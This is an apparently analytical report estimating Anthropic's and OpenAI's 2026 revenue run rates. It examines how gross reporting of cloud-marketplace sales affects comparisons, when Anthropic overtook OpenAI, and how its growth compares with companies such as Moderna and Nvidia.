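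The cut could have been higher in April 2026 than in 2025. The Information's sources said that Amazon received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon, meaning what remains after Anthropic pays Amazon to run the models. Under that kind of arrangement, Amazon's share of each sale rises as Claude becomes cheaper to run. A cut of 16% would correspond to a gross margin of 32%. Patience put Anthropic's overall gross margin at roughly 50% in June 2026, based on leaked projections, which would correspond to a cut of roughly 25%.

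Profit-sharing also caps the adjustment at $7.2 billion. The adjustment would reach that amount if running Claude cost nothing, because half of the gross profit would then be half of the price. The cap is firm only for Amazon, because the terms with Google and Microsoft are not public.

| Assumption | Adjustment | Run rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 44% through marketplaces, 16% cut | $2.1 billion | $27.9 billion |
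| 48% through marketplaces, 16% cut | $2.3 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 48% through marketplaces, 25% cut | $3.6 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 48% through marketplaces, 50% cut (running Claude costs nothing) | $7.2 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Dresser's estimate | $8 billion | $22 billion |

Two other reports support the upper rows. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%, or $1.8 billion to $3 billion on $30 billion. PYMNTS reported forecasts from early 2026 that the cloud companies' cut would rise to $1.9 billion that year and $6.4 billion in 2027, roughly one-tenth of projected revenue. Neither report is independent of Anthropic, since the first relies on an unnamed person with access to its figures and the second on its own forecasts.

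Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing how much it pays each cloud company and how much it earns through each, which Strauss and O'Reilly complain it has not done. Until it does, the best available estimate of its net run rate in early April is $26 billion to $28 billion, with the upper half of that range somewhat more likely. Dresser's adjustment looks two to four times too large.

She may have reached $8 billion by applying OpenAI's own terms to Anthropic. If the cloud companies kept 80% of Claude sales, as Microsoft does on Azure, an overstatement of $8 billion would imply $10 billion of marketplace sales. That is a third of the run rate, close to the 32% share that Anthropic had in 2024. OpenAI has not confirmed this guess. With the 48% share, OpenAI's terms would give a larger adjustment of about $11.5 billion. But the adjusted figure would be the revenue of a company with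 different contracts, one that did not have to pay for the computing behind those sales.

Net reporting would also change Anthropic's growth rate very little. Marketplaces accounted for about the same share of sales in 2025 as in early 2026, so subtracting a 16% cut for the cloud companies lowers both the starting and ending run rates by 7% to 8%. The run rate would rise from about $8.3 billion to $27.7 billion, instead of from $9 billion to $30 billion, and would still more than triple in a little over three months.

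### OpenAI's $70 billion

In the autumn OpenAI grossed up its own revenue. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Other outlets carried the figure. Mills attributed it to people familiar with OpenAI's finances and did not say how they had counted sales through partners.

There was some reason to ask, because on September 3 Axios had described OpenAI as on track to exceed $40 billion, in an article about this same difference in accounting. A rise from around $40 billion to almost $70 billion in under four weeks would have been extraordinary even for this industry.

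The Financial Times reported a lower figure on October 8, and *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, confirmed it through a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, after indicating at a separate event that it was approaching $70 billion. The source said the gap came mainly from an attempt to produce a direct comparison with Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, also wrote that investors had wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method, so OpenAI had tried to "gross up" its own.

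Nothing suggests that OpenAI's sales fell between the two reports. But the $70 billion was not comparable with earlier figures for OpenAI, and a reader who treated it as comparable would have overstated the company's revenue by 40%. Anthropic's gross revenue appears in audited accounts, whereas the $70 billion was a calculation for investors. OpenAI's accounts would show revenue calculated that way only if the company changed its policy.

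Gross reporting adds about 40% to OpenAI's run rate, while net reporting takes perhaps 7% to 12% off Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure probably changes more because the company keeps only 20 cents of each dollar customers spend on its models through Azure. If it kept the same share of all its partner sales, a $20 billion difference between gross and net would mean that customers were spending about $25 billion a year on its models through cloud companies, and that OpenAI was counting $5 billion of it.

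The real split is uncertain because OpenAI had also begun selling through Amazon. In the April memo, Dresser called demand from that partnership "frankly staggering". Mills writes that OpenAI records its share of certain partner sales, but Reuters reports that it excludes revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. If OpenAI counted none of its partner sales, the $20 billion would be the whole amount.

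The growth rate in Mills' first story is more plausible than the total. According to Reuters, OpenAI reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Its run rate at the start of July was presumably a little higher, perhaps $30 billion. Growth of 70% from that level gives about $50 billion, so the rate seems roughly right under OpenAI's own method.

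## Whether Anthropic had passed OpenAI

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $24 billion to $25 billion. But OpenAI earned more revenue in the first quarter, and Anthropic did not lead for a full quarter until the second.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate in early April, each company's own method | $30 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic, by 20% to 25% |
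| The same, both without the cloud companies' cut | $26–28 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic, by 4% to 17% |
| The same, both at the full price customers paid | $30 billion | $25–35 billion | Unclear |
| Recognized revenue, first quarter | $4.73 billion | $5.7 billion | OpenAI, by 20% |
| Recognized revenue, second quarter | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion | Anthropic, by 72% |
| Recognized revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | Anthropic, by 70% |
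| Latest run rate, each company's own method | about $81 billion (October 31) | about $50 billion (November 10) | Anthropic, by about 60% |

The quarterly rankings are the same under any plausible way of counting sales through cloud companies, but the early April ranking depends on the method because Anthropic and OpenAI were much closer in revenue then.

### OpenAI's run rate in early April

The $25 billion figure for OpenAI comes from The Information's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*. That headline still has Anthropic behind, so the figure probably predates April 6 and may cover earlier weeks than Anthropic's $30 billion.

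OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which leaked later, allows an estimate of its run rate for the same weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026) put first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) put second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion. Annualized, these figures are about $23 billion around mid-February and $27 billion around mid-May. If revenue grew steadily in between, the four weeks before April 6 would annualize to about $24.6 billion.

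The figures of $24 billion and $25 billion for OpenAI both look about right, which put Anthropic ahead by roughly $5 billion to $6 billion on each company's own numbers. The remaining question is how much of that lead came from Anthropic counting the full price of sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which OpenAI does not do.

### How large a cut would erase the lead

Suppose Anthropic had left out the part of each marketplace sale that the cloud companies keep. Its lead would disappear if that cut exceeded:

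break-even cut = (Anthropic's run rate − OpenAI's run rate) ÷ (Anthropic's run rate × share sold through marketplaces)

If 44% of the $30 billion came through marketplaces, those sales were $13.2 billion. If OpenAI's figure was $25 billion, Anthropic led by $5 billion, and deducting 38% of its marketplace sales would erase that lead. If OpenAI's figure was $24 billion, the lead was $6 billion and the deduction would have to be 45%. The marketplace share was probably nearer 48% in early April, which lowers both required deductions a little.

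| Share sold through marketplaces | Ahead of $25 billion unless the clouds keep more than | Ahead of $24 billion unless the clouds keep more than |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 38% | 45% |
| 48% | 35% | 42% |

The cloud companies kept about 16% of the price in 2025, and perhaps 25% by spring 2026 if they were taking half of the gross profit. For that half to reach even 35% of the price, Anthropic would have needed a gross margin of 70%, well above the roughly 50% that Patience reported. Anthropic was therefore very likely still ahead on this basis, though possibly by as little as $1 billion.

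OpenAI's figure isn't fully net either, because it counted direct sales before OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Deducting that payment as well would reduce OpenAI's run rate to about $20 billion and widen Anthropic's lead. This comparison would show what each company had left after paying its partners, but it is further from what either company reports.

### Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full

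The comparison is less favorable to Anthropic if both companies count the full price customers pay. When OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar spent on its models through Microsoft's Azure, every $1 it records represents $5 of customer spending, so counting the full price adds $4. If OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion, it would have needed $1.25 billion of recorded Azure revenue to close the $5 billion gap. If its run rate was $24 billion, it would have needed $1.5 billion to close a $6 billion gap. It seems quite possible that OpenAI had that much Azure revenue, since it would be only 5% or 6% of the total.

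The only public evidence on the actual amount is from September, when OpenAI tried to match Anthropic's method and its annualized revenue figure rose from almost $50 billion to almost $70 billion. The same 40% increase would have raised OpenAI's April figure to between $34 billion and $35 billion, above Anthropic's $30 billion.

The increase was probably smaller in April, since partner sales mostly come from businesses, and OpenAI's business sales grew much faster than its other sales over the summer. Mills reported in late September that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. OpenAI had also only recently begun selling through Amazon. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that the Azure contract had limited the company's sales through other clouds, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal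 report.

Friar's other figures allow a rough correction. She said that enterprise revenue doubled from the second quarter to the third, that consumer revenue grew 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. So enterprise sales were about 37% of revenue in the second quarter. In September, the $20 billion difference would correspond to about $5 billion of recorded partner revenue, a fifth of enterprise revenue. If partners also accounted for a fifth of enterprise revenue in April, counting their sales in full would have brought OpenAI to about $32 billion.

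That estimate is slightly above Anthropic's $30 billion, but it is too rough to settle the ranking. It assumes that the Azure terms applied to all partner sales and that the mix of customers in early April was the same as in the second quarter. OpenAI has not disclosed how much customers were spending on its models through cloud companies at the time, so nobody outside the companies can say which was larger when both are measured by Anthropic's method.

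### When Anthropic moved ahead

Anthropic was growing so quickly that these accounting choices change the date it passed OpenAI by only about a month. The Anthropic column below repeats the monthly estimates used earlier to check the run rate. The OpenAI column divides that company's $5.7 billion for the quarter among the three months, assuming steady growth from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the next.

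| Month in 2026 | Anthropic (estimated) | OpenAI (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1.04 billion | $1.87 billion |
| February | $1.36 billion | $1.77 billion |
| March | $2.31 billion | $2.06 billion |

By the companies' own accounting methods, Anthropic's daily sales passed OpenAI's around March 7. If Anthropic leaves out the cloud companies' cut, the date moves to mid-March. Even with the $8 billion adjustment in Dresser's memo, the date falls in the first ten days of April. If OpenAI instead adds 40% for partner sales, it falls in the first half of April.

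These dates could easily be off by a week or more, since they are calculated from rounded run rates and assume smooth growth. They also refer to the pace of sales on a given day, which the run rate lags by about two weeks. Still, a reader who rejected Anthropic's accounting in April had reason to doubt that the company was ahead that week, but not to expect OpenAI to stay ahead for long.

### Earlier than forecast

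In December 2025, Dario Amodei thought it more likely than not that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Extending the growth rates of 2025 would have given a similar answer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic accounted for $9 billion of that, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. The combined figure had grown more than fourfold in 2025 and Anthropic's ninefold, from $1 billion, so OpenAI's must have at least tripled.

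At those rates, Anthropic would have caught up after ten months to a year, in the last months of 2026, but it took only about three months. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, while OpenAI's rose by less than a fifth. Anthropic caught up sooner than forecast both because it grew faster and because OpenAI grew more slowly. If OpenAI had kept up its 2025 pace, its run rate would have been about $28 billion by early April, and Anthropic would have been ahead by only $2 billion.

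### The first two quarters

OpenAI was ahead in the first quarter of 2026, with $5.7 billion of revenue against Anthropic's $4.73 billion. The OpenAI figure comes from documents the company shared with shareholders, which The Information obtained and reported on June 16. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives more detail from the same report, including that OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled from a year earlier.

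Anthropic remains behind OpenAI in that quarter under either accounting method. Deducting the cloud companies' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue to between $4.2 billion and $4.4 billion, and counting partner sales in full would raise OpenAI's. An April claim that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI could still be right about current sales, even though Anthropic had less revenue in the quarter that had just ended.

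OpenAI's relative lead had already narrowed a great deal. In 2024 it had $3.7 billion of revenue, more than nine times Anthropic's total. In 2025 it had $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion.

By late May, reporters were describing Anthropic as clearly ahead. The Information's *Anthropic Is Likely Generating at Least 35% More Revenue Than OpenAI* (2026), published on May 26, also reported that OpenAI's monthly revenue had grown more than 50% over the first five months of the year, roughly in line with the company's projections. OpenAI's run rate was $21 billion at the start of the year, so that growth would have taken it to about $32 billion, and a 35% lead would have put Anthropic at about $43 billion.

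The estimate proved cautious. Anthropic soon announced that its run rate had passed $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to only about $27 billion a year. Either OpenAI's growth came very late in those five months or The Information overestimated it.

The Wall Street Journal reported on August 18 that Anthropic's sales exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, at $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion. Citing the report, PYMNTS writes that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter while Anthropic's had more than doubled. The Journal attributed the difference to slower growth at ChatGPT and the continued success of Claude Code. It did not name its sources, but Anthropic's S-1 later confirmed the $11.6 billion figure.

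This lead is far too large for accounting differences to explain. If 48% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came through marketplaces, the cloud companies would have had to keep 87% of that portion for Anthropic's remaining revenue to match OpenAI's. Adding 40% to OpenAI's revenue gives $9.4 billion, which is still more than $2 billion below Anthropic's.

### From August to November

OpenAI recovered in the third quarter. In mid-August its co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in an internal message that the company's run rate had reached $40 billion, Axios reported on August 17. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Brockman probably used OpenAI's usual method, because his figure fits the $10 billion in revenue that OpenAI later reported for July to September. The midpoint of that quarter was mid-August, and its revenue works out to about $40 billion a year.

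The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was up nearly 50% from the second quarter, and according to 杨's summary, Friar gave the same figures on November 10. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.956 billion, up 47%. Anthropic's lead grew from $4.9 billion to about $7 billion but hardly changed as a percentage, because both companies grew at almost the same rate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's recovery to new models, price cuts and AI agents that automate work for its customers.

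Neither company's third-quarter revenue is audited, and OpenAI has disclosed its figure only to investors and reporters, not in a public filing. OpenAI has put off any stock market listing until 2027, so its full accounts may not be public for some time.

The latest run rates show a similar gap, but it is less certain what they measure. Anthropic's figure of $81 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), follows the company's usual formula and counts marketplace sales at full price. OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion includes only its own share of certain partner sales. Friar gave that figure on November 10, but it is almost the same as OpenAI's figure for September, so OpenAI seems to have grown little in October, while Anthropic's run rate rose by 14%.

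By Anthropic's method, the two companies' run rates were nearly equal at the end of September, at about $71 billion for Anthropic and almost $70 billion for OpenAI. If partner sales still added $20 billion to OpenAI's figure at the end of October, Anthropic led by about 16% at that point, compared with the 60% lead in the published run rates.

The difference between the two methods may soon matter more for OpenAI. According to 杨, Friar said Anthropic had shown her how well sales through other companies' clouds could work, and that she expected them to be a strong source of growth for OpenAI in 2027. If OpenAI keeps recording only its own share of those sales, its reported revenue will leave out a growing part of what customers spend on its models.

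## How the growth compares with earlier companies

Anthropic's run rate doubled about every 55 days between the end of 2025 and April 6, 2026. Google, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI took much longer to double at a similar size. But for a while, Moderna in 2021 and Nvidia in 2023 each grew about as fast as Anthropic over the same range of revenue, so the popular claim that no company had ever grown like this needs some qualification.

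### The run rates since the start of 2025

Anthropic published most of the larger figures itself, often when it raised money. In September 2025 it gave figures for the start of that year and for August (Anthropic, 2025), and in October it confirmed another to reporters (The Japan Times, 2025). It published two more in 2026, one in February (Anthropic, 2026) and one on May 28 (Anthropic, 2026).

Press reports fill the gaps, mostly with leaked figures. The main ones are Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025), Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei*, The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* (relaying Bloomberg's reporting), and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

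| Date | Run rate | Stated or leaked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | Press report | Big Technology |
| End of March 2025 | $2 billion | Leaked | Reuters |
| End of May 2025 | $3 billion | Leaked | Reuters |
| July 2025 | nearly $4.5 billion | Press report | Big Technology |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
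| October 2025 | approaching $7 billion | Stated | The Japan Times |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
| Early March 2026 | over $19 billion | Leaked | The Decoder |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Stated | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Leaked | Reuters |
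| September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Calculated by a reporter | Ehsan |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Stated in the S-1 | Ehsan |

The two figures for March 2025 look inconsistent. Osawa and Mascarenhas also reported the lower one in *Anthropic’s Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering ‘Manus’ Sensation*. They defined it as the past month's revenue times 12, so it may reflect sales in February. The leaked $19 billion is easier to reconcile, since steady growth from $14 billion to $30 billion would have passed that level around March 5.

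Anthropic grew faster than it had expected. People familiar with its plans told Reuters in October 2025 that it was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, according to The Japan Times. Its run rate probably passed $26 billion before the end of March.

### Doubling times

The time a company takes to double its revenue is a convenient way to compare periods of different lengths. If the run rate goes from R₁ to R₂ over a number of days:

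doubling time = days × ln 2 ÷ ln(R₂ ÷ R₁)

For example, going from $1 billion to $9 billion takes 3.17 doublings. Anthropic did this in 365 days, or 115 days per doubling.

| Period | Run rate | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 365 | 115 days |
| End of 2025 to April 6, 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 96 | 55 days |
| April 6 to October 31, 2026 | $30 billion to $81 billion | 208 | 145 days |

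Doubling time accounts for both a company's starting size and the length of the period being measured. Percentage increases don't account for the length of the period. Anthropic's run rate grew about twice as fast between New Year and April 6 as it did in 2025, but the percentage increase was 233%, compared with 800% for the whole of 2025. Dollar increases favor whichever company started out larger.

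Smaller companies have an advantage when growth rates are compared, because finding a second billion dollars of sales is presumably easier than finding a second thirty billion. A fair comparison therefore has to follow Anthropic and the earlier company over the same range of revenue.

Revenue reported in the accounts grew at a similar pace to the run rate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the S-1 shows that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times revenue in the last quarter of 2024, which means it doubled about every 100 days. The run rate doubled every 104 days on average from the end of 2024 to September 30, 2026.

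Confusing these time periods can greatly inflate growth figures. According to InterCapital's figures, Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a little over threefold. Yet InterCapital also writes that Dario Amodei told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in that quarter alone. Amodei was probably describing an annual pace, since a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

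### Earlier companies over the same range

Each row of the table compares how long Anthropic and another company took to grow between the same two levels of revenue. Anthropic's times are based on its run rates and assume steady growth between the known dates. The Google row instead uses annual revenue for both companies.

| Company | Revenue range | Time taken | Anthropic's time |
|---|---|---|---|
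| Snowflake | $1 billion to $2 billion | 18 months | 3 months |
| Google | $0.4 billion to $6 billion | 3 years | 1 year to reach $4.6 billion |
| Moderna | $2.3 billion to $29 billion | 1 year | 1 year |
| OpenAI | $13 billion to $40 billion | 1 year | 3 months |
| Nvidia | $29 billion to $72 billion | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tesla and Meta | $10 billion to $100 billion | 7 years | 10 months to reach $81 billion |

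The Snowflake figure comes from Tong and Dastin, who quoted an observer with no inside knowledge of Anthropic's sales. He cautioned that the comparison was imprecise because Anthropic also sells subscriptions to consumers.

OpenAI is the company most similar to Anthropic, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster and much less evenly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, growing 3.2-fold a year, or doubling about every 218 days. A year later it was over $40 billion, according to You and Bye, who also write for Epoch AI, so OpenAI kept up nearly the same pace for almost three years.

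According to The Decoder, Epoch AI searched the past fifty years and found only seven US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took ten. A tenfold increase in seven years means that sales doubled about every 25 months.

Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* gives longer times to reach $100 billion: 28 years for Microsoft, 18 for Amazon, 14 for Google and 11 for Facebook (now Meta). Those counts seem to start from much lower revenue, perhaps around $1 billion. They can't start from the companies' founding, because Microsoft was founded in 1975 and first passed $100 billion in 2018. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $81 billion in 22 months.

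### Whether any company had grown this fast

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei wrote in *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) that he had looked for "any company — in any industry, in any era" that had scaled organic revenue as quickly at this level, and had not found one. Fortune (2026) also called the growth unprecedented for a company of Anthropic's size. You and Bye were more careful, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were growing "about as fast as, or faster than" any company of their size.

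VandeHei's examples do not test the claim very well. He wrote that Anthropic grew nearly four times as much in a quarter as Google had in three years, but this compares dollar increases ($21 billion against $5.6 billion) between companies of very different sizes. Over a similar range, Anthropic's audited revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, while Google took three years to go from about $400 million to $6 billion. That difference is smaller but still large. For Standard Oil, he gave the number of years it took to dominate its industry but no revenue figures.

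He also left out Moderna, which grew about as fast while selling its Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna's reported revenue rose from $571 million in the last quarter of 2020 to $7.2 billion in the last quarter of 2021, or from $2.3 billion to $29 billion annualized. Anthropic's run rate grew from and to about the same levels in almost exactly the same time, from April 2025 to April 2026.

VandeHei could reasonably exclude Moderna, since governments bought most of its vaccine and he contrasted Anthropic with companies that had grown through government contracts or acquisitions. But excluding it makes his claim narrower than "any industry, in any era" suggests. Moderna also shows that such growth can be short-lived. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $6.8 billion, less than it had earned in that one quarter.

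Nvidia is harder to exclude, because at the same size it grew at least as fast as Anthropic did after April 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $7.2 billion for the quarter ending in April 2023 and $18.1 billion for the quarter ending that October, as companies rushed to buy its AI chips. Its annualized revenue rose from $29 billion to $72 billion in six months, doubling about every 137 days. Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion on April 6, 2026, to about $71 billion on September 30, doubling every 142 days.

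Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to $30 billion in 96 days, while Moderna took more than eight months to cover that range and Nvidia took years. This is the part of VandeHei's claim that holds up, and he was probably right about it, at least among companies whose quarterly sales are public. Nobody seems to have searched older records thoroughly enough to support a claim about every era.

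### What can mislead in these comparisons

Comparing Anthropic's run rate with another company's annual revenue makes Anthropic look larger and further along than it was. The comparison with Tesla and Meta has this problem. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was only $35.3 billion, based on Sacra's quarterly figures. Its annual revenue will pass $10 billion for the first time in 2026. To pass $100 billion in 2027, its sales that year would have to average about 23% above October's pace. It would then have gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in one year instead of seven.

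Gross reporting barely changes the growth rate in either 2025 or early 2026. If the cloud companies kept 16% of marketplace sales throughout, the net run rate would have grown 8.8-fold in 2025 instead of ninefold, and the doubling time would have been a day or two longer. Google's early figures are gross in a similar sense, because it counts advertising revenue before subtracting partner websites' share.

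Inflation matters mainly for deciding which companies were the same size. US consumer prices have risen nearly sixfold since 1976, so a company with $10 billion in sales then was as large as one with almost $60 billion today. A list that uses the same dollar threshold for fifty years therefore compares companies of quite different sizes. Inflation also slightly overstates older companies' growth. At 3% a year, it adds about 23% over seven years but less than 1% over Anthropic's 96 days, so correcting for it would increase Anthropic's lead over these companies.

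A more serious complication is that a company can grow very quickly by winning customers from a larger competitor, even if the market as a whole is not growing. Google in 2002 and Tesla a decade ago may also have taken sales from competitors, so this is not unique to Anthropic, but it matters to anyone using the run rate to judge demand for AI.

Business taken from OpenAI can explain only a small part of Anthropic's growth. OpenAI's revenue was still rising in early 2026, and in early April its run rate was only $3 billion to $4 billion below where its 2025 pace would have put it. Even if all of that missing revenue went to Anthropic, it would account for less than a fifth of the $21 billion in run rate that Anthropic had added since the end of 2025. Anthropic may also have taken business from Google and others, but nobody outside those companies can measure how much.

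### Anthropic and OpenAI combined

To deal with this problem, You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic then raises the total only if they spend more.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth at an annual pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 224 days |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 164 days |
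| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 126 days |

The combined run rate also accelerated, but much less than Anthropic's. You and Bye put it at about $55 billion at the end of March 2026, so it was doubling roughly every 103 days that quarter, compared with every 55 days for Anthropic's. The combined rate grew more slowly because OpenAI, which started the year more than twice as large as Anthropic, was growing much more slowly.

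Even so, the combined growth is much faster than the earlier records. The combined run rate went from $10 billion around April 2025 to $100 billion in August 2026, about 16 months later. The two companies' combined annual revenue first exceeded $10 billion in 2025, when it was about $17.7 billion. If sales only hold at their level from the third quarter of 2026, annual revenue will pass $100 billion in 2027, two years after it passed $10 billion, compared with seven years for Tesla and Meta.

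You and Bye point out that the sum combines figures from two companies that count cloud sales differently. A customer who switched to Claude through a cloud company could therefore raise the total without spending more. The same mismatch affects the totals at the start and end of each period, so it is unlikely to explain a rise from $30 billion to $105 billion.

### The slowdown after April

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, to 47% from 144% in the second quarter, Nolan reported. That lengthens the doubling time from about 70 days to 165. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic also added less revenue than in the previous quarter for the first time on record, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

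The run rates suggest that the main slowdown began earlier, around mid-May, and that growth dipped further in August and September before recovering. Quarterly growth compares the average of one quarter with the average of the next, so a change of pace can take months to show up in it. Assuming the run rate passed $47 billion in mid-May, it grew as follows:

- From April 6 to mid-May it doubled about every 60 days.
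- From mid-May to the end of July it doubled about every 165 days.
- In August and September it rose only from $65 billion to $71 billion, a pace that would take 480 days to double.
- In October it rose to $81 billion, which brought the doubling time back to about 163 days.

The August and September figure is the least certain because it combines a leak with Ehsan's own calculation, but the third-quarter accounts support it, since revenue for the quarter annualizes to about $68 billion. Mowshowitz predicted in late October that growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. The October figure fits his prediction but covers only one month.

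Most fast-growing software companies grow more slowly as they get larger. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites an analysis by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, of data from the investment firm ICONIQ. Once these companies passed $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. ICONIQ has invested in Anthropic, though this pattern does little to make the company look good.

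Anthropic grew 800% in 2025, and its run rate then doubled three more times, from $9 billion to about $72 billion. On ICONIQ's pattern, growth should have slowed to between 100% and 240% a year by then. Growth instead sped up in early 2026, but from the end of July to the end of October the run rate grew at a pace of about 140% a year, which is within the expected range. Anthropic may have returned to the usual slowdown after a few exceptional months.

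Helped by the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024, according to You and Bye. They suggest that coding tools may have given Anthropic a similar temporary boost, but they do not rule out further jumps as AI models improve.

Growth had to slow at some point, because a run rate of $30 billion that kept doubling every 55 days would exceed the size of the world economy in about two years. The S-1's warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, partly reflects this limit. Even so, attendees at an investor meeting in October complained about the slower quarterly growth, according to a Reuters report cited by Cape Fear Advisors.

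Anthropic itself also planned for much slower growth. Reuters reported in August that the company was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. To reach that from October's run rate, Anthropic would need to double its sales only about once every 16 months.

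## Who was paying, and how firm the revenue was

Businesses paying for usage supplied about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the five largest customers probably supplied more than a quarter. Many customers could cut their spending at short notice, but most of the evidence shows them raising it. However, the largest accounts seem to have nearly stopped growing in the third quarter.

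### Usage fees, subscriptions and products

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion Anthropic recognized in the first half of the year came from enterprise customers paying usage fees. That leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. Subtracting these amounts from the nine-month totals gives $13.2 billion of usage fees and about $3.7 billion of subscriptions for the third quarter alone, more than each brought in over the previous six months.

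Revenue by product is harder to find. The best figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic passes $30B ARR after Pentagon clash*. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total run rate at the time. Claude Code's weekly users had more than doubled since January 1, and its business subscriptions had quadrupled.

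Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that Claude Code was "the biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth. He may be right, but Claude Code can't explain all of it. Between February 12 and April 6, the company's run rate rose by $16 billion. Even if Claude Code's run rate had quadrupled to $10 billion in those eight weeks, it would have accounted for less than half of the increase.

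Programming as a whole probably contributed more than that, because other companies' coding tools also pay to use Claude. The release of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February helped too, since more capable models let customers hand over longer tasks, which use more tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effects of coding demand and new models, because when a better model leads a developer to do more work in Claude Code, the added revenue counts under both.

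Sacra gives no revenue for several newer products it describes, including Cowork for office tasks, Claude Security for finding software vulnerabilities, and a service that runs customers' AI agents for $0.08 per hour on top of token fees. It also reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but this is weak evidence of how much Deloitte spends, because most of Anthropic's revenue depends on use.

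### What the count of 1,000 customers shows

The 1,000 large customers in Anthropic's April post would account for only $1 billion, or about 3% of the $30 billion run rate, if each spent the $1 million minimum. The other $29 billion had to come from large customers spending more than the minimum or from smaller customers, and the count doesn't show how much came from each.

The S-1 allows a better estimate, though for a later date. The table uses customer numbers from Rijo and revenue from Sacra, both for the twelve months to September 30, 2026.

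| Revenue from the customer in twelve months | Customers | Revenue if each paid only the minimum | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | about 250 | $2.5 billion | not disclosed |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $1.7 billion | not disclosed |
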